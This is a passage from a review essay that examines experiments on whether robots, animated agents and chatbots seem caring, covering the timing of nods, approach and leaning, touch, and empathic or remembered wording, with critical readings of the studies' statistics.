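Early attempts to isolate timing gave mixed results. *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007) describes one experiment in which an animated character was more persuasive when it copied a listener's head movements four seconds later, and another that found no significant benefit from similar copying.

Gratch and colleagues showed people a training video about sexual harassment at work and asked them to retell it, most of them to an animated character on a large screen. For 24 speakers, the character nodded in response to features of their voice, such as changes in pitch, and mirrored their shifts of posture. For another 24, the yoked control group, it replayed movements recorded with a previous speaker. For 20 more, it copied the head and body movements of a real listener. The last 20 talked to a listener face to face.

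| Average rating or rate | Well-timed program | Replayed movements | Copied from a real listener | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport (0–8) | 5.04 | 4.79 | 4.46 | 5.53 |
| Likeable (0–7) | 4.15 | 4.67 | 4.55 | 4.63 |
| Trustworthy (0–7) | 3.65 | 4.56 | 4.40 | 4.89 |
| Helpful feedback (0–8) | 5.73 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.85 |
| "Um" and similar sounds per minute | 5.66 | 6.08 | 6.89 | 3.60 |

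Good timing made no significant difference to rapport. People liked and trusted the well-timed character slightly less than the one with replayed movements, but these differences were not significant either. Only large effects can be reliably detected with groups of 24, so timing may still have a smaller benefit.

Gratch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that contingency matters, because people spoke more fluently when the character's movements were well timed. They compared 12 pairs of speakers who had seen the same movements, well timed for one and replayed for the other. Speakers with the well-timed character said "um" or something like it 3.80 times a minute, against 6.11 for the others (*p* = 0.03), and stumbled about half as often. But the pairs include only half of the speakers, because several people had seen the same recording and the researchers picked one of them at random.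 Among all 48 speakers, the rates of "um" were nearly the same, at 5.66 and 6.08. The benefit to fluency may therefore depend on which speakers happened to be in the pairs.

The experimenters had told everyone that the character showed the reactions of a human listener, so speakers thought they were rating a person they could not see. Yet they found the feedback significantly less helpful when it came from a real listener than when it came from the program, although only the listener could understand the story. Gratch and colleagues suspect that the listeners often responded with facial expressions, which the system did not transmit. The listeners may also have moved less because they were watching the speaker on a screen.

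Murray, Walker and colleagues, in *Learning Backchanneling Behaviors for a Social Robot via Data Augmentation*, tested timing on more people and came closer to asking about concern. In an online study, 102 Americans told an animated version of a small home robot about things that frustrated them, such as a pet peeve. Each person talked to the robot under three conditions. In one, a neural network trained on recordings of human listeners controlled when the robot nodded. In another, the timing followed a rule based on stretches of low-pitched speech. In the third, the robot nodded at random moments, but its nods were similar in length and spacing to those of human listeners.

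People rated the trained robot as significantly better at listening and nodding than the random one. When asked to choose which robot had made them feel most heard, they also picked the trained one most often. But the three versions did not differ significantly on a second scale, which covered comfort and closeness. The statement "The robot cared about what I was saying" belonged mainly to this second scale, according to an analysis of which answers tended to go together. Because every participant met all three versions, the study would probably have detected a medium effect on closeness. People seem to have noticed the better timing and credited the robot with listening, without feeling closer to it.

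However, the trained robot's timing was not very human, which weakens the test. When Murray and colleagues tried the network on speakers not in its training data, only 23% of the nods it predicted matched a nod by the human listener. The listeners in the recordings were nodding about 21.5% of the time, so random guesses would have matched nearly as often. A robot with better timing might have a larger effect. A few people noticed nothing, and one said that talking to the robot "felt dehumanizing".

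A smaller experiment used a robot in the same room as the participants. Jensen (2018), in *Effects of Contingent Robot Response to the Situatedness of Human-Robot Interactions*, analysed sessions in which 28 people used blocks with words on them to teach English sentence structure to a 32-centimetre-tall humanoid robot. One version of the robot followed their gaze, another kept its gaze fixed and nodded in response to what they said and did, and a third looked around at random.

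People rated the gaze-following robot about one point out of seven friendlier than the random one (*p* = 0.02), but the nodding robot had no such advantage. Friendliness was one of 12 items in the questionnaire. If 12 independent items each have a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 46% chance of at least one false positive. Jensen also gives the result little weight, and later says the ratings showed no differences between the conditions.

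The three groups did behave differently. People explained grammatical ideas more often to the robot that followed their gaze than to the one that looked around at random. Those who taught the nodding robot turned to the experimenter less often than either of the other groups. People apparently took the responsive robots more seriously as pupils. A teacher can reasonably do that with any pupil who seems to be learning, whether or not the pupil is fond of the teacher.

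### Children who ask the attentive robot

Timing also affects whom young children believe. In *Young children treat robots as informants*, by Breazeal, Harris and colleagues, 17 children aged three to five met two furry robots controlled by hidden operators. One robot was contingent, meaning it looked at whoever was speaking and glanced at the toy animals they were discussing. The other repeated actions recorded in the previous session, but at random times, and looked in random directions except when speaking.

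The experimenter later showed the child an unfamiliar animal and suggested asking one of the robots what it was called. Whichever robot the child asked, both answered, one with "capy" and the other with "poba". According to MIT Media Lab's *Learning with Social Robots*, children more often asked the contingent robot and more often believed its answer.

This is evidence that the children trusted the robot's information. Among people, it makes sense to prefer an answer from someone who has been following the conversation, because that person is more likely to have understood the question. The children were mistaken to apply this to the robot, because its attentiveness had nothing to do with what the animal was called. It is also unclear what caused the preference. In Breazeal and colleagues' study, the second robot often looked elsewhere while the child was talking, so the children may have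 been avoiding a robot that seemed to ignore them rather than preferring the attentive one. Like the adults who trusted faces that gave them useful cues, the children could have trusted the robot without thinking it was kind.

### Replies that fit the story

Timing may have so little effect on closeness partly because a nod means much the same thing wherever it comes. Gratch and colleagues call this feedback generic. It signals that the listener is paying attention and that the speaker should go on, and a machine can produce it without understanding what the speaker says. They cite research on human conversation which found that people telling emotional stories expected an emotional reaction at the key moments and had trouble telling the story well without one. A listener who nods the same way at good news and bad is hardly showing concern, even if every nod is well timed.

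The content of a response can also depend on what a person said earlier. In another of Jensen's experiments, a small robot asked people whether they liked playing with Lego, then told them how to build a Lego figure. One version brought up their answer at the end, for instance by asking whether they had enjoyed the task even though they didn't like Lego. It also commented on the weather. People found this version more aware, more social and more interactive than one that asked the question and never mentioned it again. Some of the effect may come from the extra conversation. But remembering what someone likes is very easy for a machine to do, and it is closer than nodding to what people mean by concern.

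Such replies can also lower people's opinion of a robot. In another experiment, Jensen had a mobile robot guide people around an office to collect objects. People did better when the robot adjusted its directions to their movements, with phrases such as "more to the right", than when it gave a general description of where to look. But those who still did badly rated the robot lower, apparently because they held it responsible. Jensen warns that the more awareness a robot displays, the more people expect it to perceive, understand and do, and that they may overestimate it.

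The students who talked to Travis had better grounds than most for thinking that someone had followed their story, because the hidden operator had. Any who thought the listener was Travis were mistaken.

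## Does moving towards a person read as friendliness?

People often decide whether someone is friendly before either of them has spoken, partly by whether the other person comes forward or turns away. A robot can imitate this with very few moving parts. *The Greeting Machine* (Anderson-Bashan, Megidish and colleagues, 2018) describes a dome with a small ball that a magnet inside rolls over the surface. An animator, a puppeteer, a choreographer and a comic artist helped design the movements by trying them out on a puppet version. In the Approach gesture, the ball rolls from the back of the dome to the front, where the person is standing, and in the Avoid gesture it rolls the other way.

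### A ball that rolls forward

Twenty-six students took part, one at a time. Each student walked along a partition, turned at a mark on the floor and saw the machine 1.5 metres away. A hidden operator then started the machine's gesture. Each student did this eight times, with four versions of each gesture, and then talked to an interviewer for about ten minutes. The researchers sorted 750 remarks from these interviews by theme.

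Most students thought the Approach gesture meant the machine was willing to interact with them, and the Avoid gesture meant it was not. One called it "really welcoming" when it faced them. Another said that when it turned away it was trying to "pretend that I'm not here". Some thought it turned away because it was shy or afraid, and one man wondered if it had sensed that he was angry. The students reacted more strongly to Avoid than to Approach, especially when the ball ended up out of sight. But one student reacted badly even to Approach, comparing it to the stare of an aggressive dog at a gate.

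Interviews like these are good for finding out which meanings occur to people, but less good for measuring how common each meaning is. Anderson-Bashan and colleagues mostly write "most" or "some" without giving counts. Every student saw both directions, which encourages them to contrast the two, and nobody saw a ball that stayed still or rolled sideways.

The students may not have been responding to an approach. The machine itself never came closer, and they often described it as facing, looking at or staring at them. The designers had tried to avoid any resemblance to an eye or a nose, but several students evidently saw the ball as the front of a head. Their remarks may therefore be as much about gaze as about approach.

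A year later, Erel and colleagues tested whether people automatically link the ball's direction to social meanings. Twenty-four students used the same two keys to sort videos of the ball by whether it rolled to the front or the back, and words by whether they expressed willingness or unwillingness to interact. In one block, "to front" shared a key with the willing words, and in another it shared a key with the unwilling words. If the ball's direction had no social meaning for the students, the pairing should not have affected how they sorted.

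The students were slower with the mismatched pairing, at sorting both the movements (*p* < 0.004) and the words (*p* < 0.001). The test statistics imply a *d* of about 0.66 for movements and 0.84 for words, measured against how much the slowdown varied from person to person. These are medium to large effects, but they concern willingness to interact, which is not the same as friendliness. All the students were native English speakers, and English speakers call a sociable person "forthcoming" and say that a reserved one "holds back", so the test may partly have picked up this link between words.

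A greeting may also affect trust. Kumaran, Bechor and Erel (2024), in *A Social Approach for Autonomous Vehicles*, put a small faceless robot on the dashboard of a self-driving car. When a passenger got in, the robot turned to greet them, turned to the road as if checking it, and turned back to signal that the drive was about to start. Passengers with the robot reported more trust and a greater sense of safety than those without it. This may be due to the road check rather than the greeting, because checking the road makes a driver seem competent.

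### A receptionist that leans forward

Leaning is a way of approaching someone without taking a step. Patients tend to see doctors who lean forward as more empathetic. Johanson and colleagues tested whether this is also true of a robot (*The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors*, 2019). They randomly assigned 181 people at the University of Auckland to one of four versions of Nao, a small humanoid robot, which played a medical receptionist. Participants spent about three minutes following a script in which they checked in for an appointment and tried to collect a prescription.

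One version leaned forward by about 20 degrees while the participant spoke. Another disclosed things about itself, such as "I'm a little nervous about this task". A third raised the pitch of its voice by 15% for good news and lowered it by 15% for bad news, and a neutral version did none of these things.

| Measure | Forward lean | Self-disclosure | Voice pitch | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the robot | 78.8% | 76.3% | 73.3% | 69.1% |
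| People who leaned towards it | 67% | 48% | 40% | 19% |
| People who laughed | 22% | 48% | 21% | 19% |
| Engagement (total score) | 27.4 | 28.2 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Robot's empathy (total score) | 44.2 | 43.8 | 41.3 | 42.0 |

The versions differed significantly in how much people looked, leaned and laughed, but not in how engaged people said they felt or how empathetic and attentive they found the robot. People called the leaning and self-disclosing robots "stimulating" more often, but this was one of seven pairs of words they chose between. The changes in pitch, if anything, backfired, since people were more likely to call that robot boring.

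A small effect on empathy is still possible. The leaning robot scored 2.3 points higher than the neutral one (*d* of about 0.35), and an experiment with about 45 people per group would miss an effect of that size more than half the time. Johanson and colleagues also point out that 148 of the participants had never met a robot before, so they had nothing to compare it with.

The researchers argue that behaviour can be a more sensitive measure than a questionnaire. That may be true of attention, but looking and leaning are poor measures of whether people feel cared for. People may have leaned because they were copying the robot. The researchers could not check this because they had not recorded when each person leaned. As with Travis, people may also have looked longer because the robot moved. Testing a robot that leaned backwards would have helped to separate these explanations.

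### Doors and a moving chair

Ju and Takayama (2009), in *Approachability*, studied how people interpret the movements of a door, which can only open and shut. A hidden person pushed the door of a real building as people walked past it or up to it, and 48 of them filled in a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated how welcoming the door seemed at 5.92 on average when it simply opened, 6.73 when it paused while opening and 4.00 when it opened and then quickly closed. Ratings of how reluctant it seemed to let them in were 1.67, 2.18 and 4.25, in the same order. Some people who had the door shut in their faces were so offended that they refused to fill in a questionnaire, so the real gap between closing the door and the other two movements may be larger.

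The three movements did not significantly affect whether these people thought the door was thinking or meant to communicate something. In a second experiment, 51 people watched 12 short videos of the door and described what they thought it was doing. This time, the door that opened and then closed seemed less approachable but more intentional than the one that only opened.

People seem readier to look for a motive when a door shuts on them than when it lets them in, which is a problem for the idea that a friendly movement makes people see goodwill. The students' stronger reactions to the Avoid gesture fit the same pattern.

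A machine that physically approaches people can seem hostile. For *I Get It Already!* (2017), Knight, Lee and colleagues mounted a wooden chair on a robotic vacuum cleaner. Twenty-eight people stood at a high table doing a word search while a hidden operator drove the chair up to them, as if it needed to get past. The chair then paused, swivelled from side to side, or moved forward and back. Each person saw all three behaviours in random order.

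Of the people who saw the forward-and-back movement first, 44% stepped aside. Nobody did so on the first trial for either of the other movements, so this one was the easiest to understand. But people also rated it the scariest, and one wrote that the chair was "charging me like it wanted confrontation". By the third trial, when most people knew what the chair was doing, only 10% made way for this movement, compared with 60% for the swivelling one. Each percentage comes from only about nine people, but the reversal is large, and it suggests that people can understand a movement and still not welcome it.

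### Too fast or too close

Speed and distance also affect how people respond to a robot's movement. Anderson-Bashan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people took a motorised footstool's quick movement towards them as an offer to interact, as long as it was not too quick. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) reviews studies in which people felt less comfortable when a robot moved faster or passed closer, and trusted faster robots less. In one of these studies, walkers kept further away from a four-legged robot when it gazed at them, so being looked at by a large, mobile robot can put people off.

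Slowing down does not necessarily make a robot seem considerate. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human--Robot Interaction* (2026), people found a factory robot more hesitant, weaker and rougher when it slowed down while avoiding them. The rating closest to goodwill was a scale from sympathetic to antipathetic, and neither the robot's speed nor its distance clearly changed how people rated it on that scale.

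Castro-Gonzalez, Admoni and Scassellati (2016), in *Effects of Form and Motion on Judgments of Social Robots' Animacy, Likability*, had people play noughts and crosses against a robot. Smooth, lifelike movement raised the robot's likeability ratings whether or not it had a human shape, but it also made people rate the human-shaped robot as more disturbing.

Researchers who study how robots approach people often ask about safety and not about goodwill. In *CALM* (2026), for example, people pressed a button to stop a robot as it came towards them, then rated how safe they felt, how intimidating its posture was and how far it intruded on their personal space. Someone who stops a robot early may only be worried that it will hit them.

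### Touch and its purpose

Experiments on touch address care more directly. In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, Chen, King and colleagues (2013) asked 56 students to lie on a hospital bed next to Cody, a robot with two arms. Cody reached out and wiped each student's forearm with a towel, using the same movement every time. It told half of the students that it was cleaning them and told the others, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well".

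Ten of the 28 students who heard the comforting words agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 who heard that it was cleaning them. On the full ratings, the difference was a *d* of about 0.8. The students' beliefs about the purpose of the touch therefore strongly affected whether they wanted it, and they objected more to comforting than to cleaning, even though comforting sounds kinder.

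Chen and colleagues also asked the students to rate the statement "The robot cares about me" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.2 after the cleaning and 2.9 after the comforting. Both are below the neutral point of 4, and the difference between them is not significant, though an experiment of this size could have missed a moderate difference. Cody touched every student, so the experiment cannot show whether touch itself affects the rating. The students were also healthy, and people who need comfort might respond differently.

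Warning people did not help either. Cody spoke to half the students before touching them and to the rest afterwards. Those it warned were more aroused and more inclined to wish it had not touched them. A few of them said its voice startled them, which may be why. Yet 11 of the 28 students who had no warning said they would have liked one.

In *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022) showed 163 Americans videos of a robot examining and comforting a patient, either with or without touching him. On a scale from 1 to 9, the robot's average warmth rating was 4.52 with touch and 4.15 without, a *d* of about 0.16. Touch significantly raised the ratings of the humanoid Nao, but not those of Stretch, a more mechanical robot. Even this small effect is less certain than it looks. The published statistics imply well over a thousand independent ratings, so the analysis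 apparently treated each person's answers to several adjectives as if they came from different people.

Like Chen's students, the viewers preferred touch that served a practical task to touch meant as comfort. They rated the touch at 7.32 out of 9 for appropriateness when the robot was taking the patient's temperature and 4.50 when it was comforting him. They also rated whether the robot "had the patient's best interests in mind", which is close to a definition of goodwill. Sympathetic wording raised this rating from 4.98 to 5.80, but Mazursky and colleagues report no such effect of touch.

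Other experiments had more encouraging results. Chen and colleagues cite one in which people found a robot friendlier, and worked longer at a dull task, when it touched and wiped their hands. In another, an animated character squeezed people's hands through an inflatable device. This tended to make people who liked being touched by humans feel they had a better working relationship with the character, and people who disliked it feel they had a worse one.

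### Direction compared with timing

People agree more about what an approach means than about what a well-timed nod means. The interviews about the ball, the reaction times and the ratings of the door all suggest that people link the direction of a movement to whether they are welcome. In the better experiments on timing, people noticed the difference but felt no closer to the robot.

Those experiments isolated their cue more carefully, however, by showing people similar nods at the wrong moments. None of the studies described here did this for approach. The ball always rolled just after a student had turned to face it, and the receptionist leaned only while the participant was speaking, so some of the apparent effect of direction could be due to timing. The larger literature on speed and distance mostly measures comfort, which is a poor substitute for attributed goodwill because people can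 believe that something is fond of them and still be uncomfortable near it.

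## Which words make a program seem to care?

Programs that write or speak can say outright that they are concerned, which a nodding or leaning robot can't do. Researchers often ask whether such claims make a program more likeable or trustworthy. In the experiment with Laura, the animated exercise adviser, researchers also asked people whether they felt that Laura cared about them.

### A month with Laura

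Sixty people talked to Laura every day for a month. For 33 of them, Laura expressed empathy, made small talk, referred to earlier conversations and looked concerned when they felt too ill to exercise. The other 27 got the same health information from a version without these behaviours. After four weeks, the first group agreed significantly more strongly that Laura cared about them, was concerned about their welfare and liked them, and that they and Laura trusted each other. Bickmore and Picard report test statistics but no averages. These statistics and the group sizes imply effect sizes (*d*) of about 0.62 for caring, 0.57 for concern, 0.66 for liking and 0.53 for trust.

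These are medium effects, but without the averages we can't tell whether people who used the caring version thought Laura cared or only denied it less firmly. Three of the four statements also contained the ambiguous phrase "in her own unique way".

In the last session, people chose how to say goodbye. In the caring group, 69% picked "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over a plain "Bye", compared with 35% in the other group. The warmer farewell expresses a person's feelings about Laura, but it doesn't show whether they believed Laura cared about them. It may also be good manners, since people who are polite to a computer that asks for a rating might well return a month of friendly talk in the same tone.

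The interviews were more mixed than the ratings. Many people said Laura had cared, but only with qualifications. One called Laura very caring and had come to look forward to their chats about school and the weather. Another said, "Personally I detested Laura". A third did not know whether Laura had feelings, but added that "it worked for me and I'm happy".

The caring version had all of these behaviours at once, so the experiment can't show whether the empathy, the small talk or the concerned face made the difference. Bickmore and Picard say later studies should test smaller sets of the behaviours.

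### Feelings about the user

In *Computers that care*, Brave, Nass and Hutchinson (2005) distinguished empathic emotion, which a program directs at the user, from emotion about itself. Ninety-six people used an animated character that showed one kind, both or neither. Those who met the empathic character found it more likeable, trustworthy and caring, and felt more supported. The character's emotion about itself had no such effect.

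To seem caring, a program therefore has to display emotion about the user. This makes sense for people too, since someone can be very emotional about their own affairs and indifferent to yours. But the ratings of liking, trust and caring all rose together, so part of the increase may be a halo effect.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reviews studies in which users confided more deeply in chatbots that disclosed emotions, and in which mutual disclosure increased trust and made the chatbot seem more human. The robot receptionist that admitted to being nervous made people laugh more but did not reliably seem more empathetic. These results don't necessarily conflict, because trusting a machine or confiding in it is different from feeling that it cares.

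First-person emotion words can also be about the user. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Schmidmaier and colleagues with a mental health chatbot. The chatbot displayed short reactions such as "That makes me sad" where a typing indicator would normally appear, and people found it more empathetic. The chatbot refers to itself, but the sadness it expresses is about the user's trouble, so the result fits the earlier one.

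### Replies that fit what someone said

Early programs could not understand unrestricted speech well enough to respond with suitable sympathy. Designers could let people say whatever they liked and risk a poor reply, or restrict them to a menu and answer accurately. In *Practical Approaches to Comforting Users with Relational Agents*, Bickmore and Schulman (2007) tested which was more comforting. They made 16 people anxious with timed arithmetic problems, allowing each person slightly less time than they needed. A life-sized animated woman called Louise then asked how they felt.

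In one version, people chose from six answers, such as "stressed" or "disappointed", and Louise responded with words and a facial expression to match. In the other, they could talk freely. A hidden operator made Louise nod whenever they paused, but Louise always replied "Really? That is interesting to hear" with a neutral face. Everyone tried both versions, and Bickmore and Schulman analysed the answers of 15 people.

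On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their satisfaction with Louise at 3.20 after the sympathetic replies and 2.60 after talking freely. They rated how much they felt Louise cared about them at 3.07 and 2.67. Both caring ratings are below the middle of the scale, and the difference between them is not significant (*p* = 0.11). Bickmore and Schulman report the difference in satisfaction as significant, but their test statistic gives a two-tailed *p* of about 0.06. The sympathetic version did preserve people's good mood better (*p* < 0.05), and six of the eight people with a preference found it more comforting.

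The researchers conclude that accurate empathy matters more than free expression. The study supports this only weakly, partly because it is so small and partly because people who talked freely got an indifferent reply, so it compared sympathy with indifference as much as accurate empathy with free expression. Still, Louise's well-timed nods in the free version did not make up for the indifferent reply.

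Designers no longer have to choose a program's words themselves. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing and can give a fitting reply to almost anything a person types. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) contrast them with earlier robots and animated characters, whose designers wrote rules based on theories of empathy. They describe one animated character whose facial expressions were enough to make it seem to share people's feelings, and whose words added nothing significant. Most chatbots have no face, so they have to rely on words to seem caring.

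A relevant reply is better evidence of listening than a nod, because a program can hardly mention someone's quarrel with a sister unless it has processed the message. People are right to infer that the program has taken in what they wrote, but that doesn't show that it cares about it.

Words are harder to test than nods. Researchers can replay one person's nods to another, but a sympathetic reply to somebody else's story would make no sense. Instead, they usually change the model's written instructions, known as a prompt, which can alter many things about a reply at once.

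Developers can also tune a model's replies on feedback from users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kirk and colleagues in which people preferred replies from models trained on users' preferences to those from a standard model or one that simply had information about the user in its prompt. This training favours wording that people rate highly, whether or not it indicates what the model will do for them.

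It may also partly explain why models comfort people in such similar ways. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) identified ten tactics that people and models use in sympathetic replies, such as paraphrasing and validating feelings. They looked for these tactics in 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 from people. One sequence of tactics matched 83 to 90% of the models' replies, and 60 to 83% of those in a sample they had held back as a check. Human replies were more varied. A reader may find one such model reply personal, but would probably recognise the pattern after reading a hundred.

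### Announcing good intentions

Some chatbots show a short text about what they are "thinking" before they answer. Cox and colleagues used this feature to vary a chatbot's kind words while keeping the instructions for its advice the same. They asked 234 Americans to tell the chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them.

For five seconds, the chatbot showed one group text about emotional support, such as an aim to give the user "a safe and supportive environment". A second group saw text about expert knowledge, and a third saw neither. The table gives the average ratings.

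| Measure | Emotional text | Expertise text | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Respect (1–7) | 5.51 | 5.49 | 5.26 |
| Wish to talk to it again (1–7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

People rated the chatbot with the emotional text significantly warmer than the one with no text (*d* of about 0.45). Ratings of competence and respect did not differ significantly between the two. Compared with no text, the text about expertise significantly raised the score for understanding and trust.

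The group without any text also had no five-second pause, and the pause may have helped. One participant who saw the emotional text liked that the chatbot seemed to have taken its time. Comparing the two kinds of text avoids this problem because both groups waited equally long. The emotional text still produced a higher score for emotional responsiveness (*d* ≈ 0.34, *p* = 0.047), but Cox and colleagues report no significant difference in warmth.

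Emotional responsiveness comes fairly close to felt care, since the scale measures whether people felt the chatbot sympathised with them and showed interest in them. Several participants wrote that the chatbot "cared". Others found it "patronizing", and one wrote that it had tried to express sympathy but "it felt fake". Some were disappointed when neutral advice followed the caring introduction. Those who felt cared for were responding to a stated intention, much like the people who sent more money to an AI after reading that it wanted what was best for them.

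Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, changed a chatbot's whole manner. Each of 115 people had 18 exchanges with it about a single topic, such as biology or relationship advice. For 58, prompts set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, the prompts varied affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels). The table shows how many points each rating rose on a seven-point scale when the prompt changed from minimal to maximal.

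| What the prompt changed | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence | Closeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 2.83 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Competence | 0.86 | 2.97 | 0.41 | 2.31 |
| Affective empathy | 1.31 | No significant effect | 0.27 | No significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Sharing people's feelings made the chatbot seem much warmer but did not make people trust it more. Trust depended mainly on competence. A more competent chatbot also seemed warmer, which is consistent with a halo effect.

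None of the prompts made people feel very close to the chatbot. Average closeness ranged from about 1.7 to 2.5 out of 7, depending on the topic and group. Most of the gains in closeness and trust came between the minimal and medium levels. The minimal level was unnatural, as the motionless Travis was, so the experiment may measure people's dislike of a cold chatbot more than their appreciation of a very warm one.

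### Feeling understood without feeling closer

Chatbots often validate people's feelings by telling them that the feelings make sense. In the conversations that *Generative Confidants* (2026) examined, chatbots called people's reactions "completely normal" or "totally understandable", and a few people wrote in their diaries that they had felt validated. For *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 people rated replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment. They scored language models higher than human writers on validation, taking the person's perspective and suggesting what to do. Human experts scored slightly lower on validation than other people did (*d* = 0.19).

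This comparison is between authors, not phrases. A model's reply might differ in its wording, but it might also be longer or better written, and any of these differences could affect the ratings. People also feel less heard when they think a comparable reply comes from an AI, according to *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026).

Paraphrasing may show understanding better than general approval does. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 15 people. Those who thought it listened well mentioned that it had paraphrased their answers. Stock acknowledgements such as "wow, that's interesting" made it seem less attentive, and participants noticed how often it used them. These acknowledgements made up 27.1% of the chatbot's turns, while paraphrases made up 7.0%. The study did not test whether people who heard more paraphrases felt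 better understood, but participants' reports fit the idea that a reply has to respond to something specific the person said.

Remembering details from earlier conversations should be an even better sign of interest, since people tend to remember what matters to them. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested a stress-management chatbot that could refer to measurements from a user's wearable device. Of its users, 40.7% praised its memory or its use of data. They were less likely than the comparison group to doubt that the chatbot understood them, though the two groups rated the recommendations about the same.

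Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether memory also brings people closer to a chatbot. They had 992 people discuss relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair a friendship, with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had summaries of their previous conversations, another group's had a profile from a survey they filled in beforehand, and the third group's had no personal information.

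The two groups whose model had personal information about them rated it much higher than the third group did on knowing them and tailoring its responses (*d* of 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the survey profile). But they did not feel closer to it. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the survey profile and 4.16 with neither. Ratings of how friendly, kind and pleasant the model was did not differ significantly either.

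This null result is fairly convincing, because the statistics imply that the true effect of memory on closeness is probably no more than about a quarter of a point in either direction. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points with each session in all three groups, so repeated conversation seems to have mattered more than what the model remembered. However, the study lasted only five days and gave people a new topic each day, so memory had less chance to matter than it would in a long acquaintance.

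The result also separates two parts of perceived responsiveness that the experiments with Travis combined. People can feel that a partner knows them without feeling that the partner is any kinder. For example, shopkeepers may remember what you usually buy because it is good for business.

Memory may still affect what people think a chatbot is. In another experiment that Akbulut and colleagues describe, giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations did not make it more appealing, but people were more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. They also became more inclined to think that AI is conscious.

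Individual reactions also differ. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared chatbots that presented themselves as remembering or forgetting their users. Some people felt closer to one that continued an earlier conversation, while others were uneasy that it had kept their answers. Several felt less close because they did not believe that chatbots have emotions. An average effect near zero could therefore hide real effects in both directions.

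Between people, follow-up questions are another sign of interest. *Is That Clear?* (2026) tested clarifying questions, which a language model asks about a request before answering it. People who answered them spent less time checking the response, whether or not it contained errors. They also took about 27% less time to evaluate it once they had opened the evaluation questions. They may have trusted the model more because it seemed to have listened, or needed less time because they had already thought the request through. In either case, time spent checking does not measure whether people felt the model cared about them.

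### Pauses, voices, apologies and first messages

Some cues, such as how long a reply takes, don't depend on its content. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) delayed a language model's answers by 2, 9 or 20 seconds while 240 people used it to write or give advice (*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*). On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers as more thoughtful after 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11) than after 2 seconds (5.76). The effect size for the difference between 2 and 9 seconds is about *d* = 0.31. Trust did not change significantly.

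"Thoughtful" here meant attentive to the details of the task, not considerate. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 thought it meant the model was thinking or processing, although the researchers had just held back the text. This makes it more plausible that the pause in Cox and colleagues' experiment helped make the chatbot seem warm.

The visible signs of a pause may matter too. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) cites studies in which people preferred a short delay to a long one or none, because it seemed more realistic. In another cited study, a typing indicator gave inexperienced users a stronger sense of social presence. But people waiting under time pressure for a human partner's message felt that the partner was less involved, even when they could see that the partner was typing.

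A voice can carry tone as well as words, so it might convey concern better than text. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. People spent the most time with the expressive voice, at 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text.

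After accounting for time spent, people who used a chatbot with an expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and those who used one with a neutral voice scored 0.07 lower. These advantages shrank or disappeared with heavier use. The prompts for the two voices also changed what the chatbot said, so the differences may not come from sound. The main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, dependence and problematic use, and someone can feel cared for by a chatbot without depending on it.

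People want more from an apology than sympathy. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot had made a mistake, and asked them to choose between two apologies. Each apology was a bare "I'm sorry", an expression of sympathy or an explanation of what had gone wrong, followed by the same correction. People generally preferred the explanation. But they favoured sympathy when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, apparently because that apology acknowledged that the stereotype could hurt. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference to a scientific article.

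Participants chose between two apologies each time, on behalf of a fictional user called Alice, and had no option to choose neither. The results therefore show which apology people think is suitable, but not whether any apology would make them feel that a chatbot cares.

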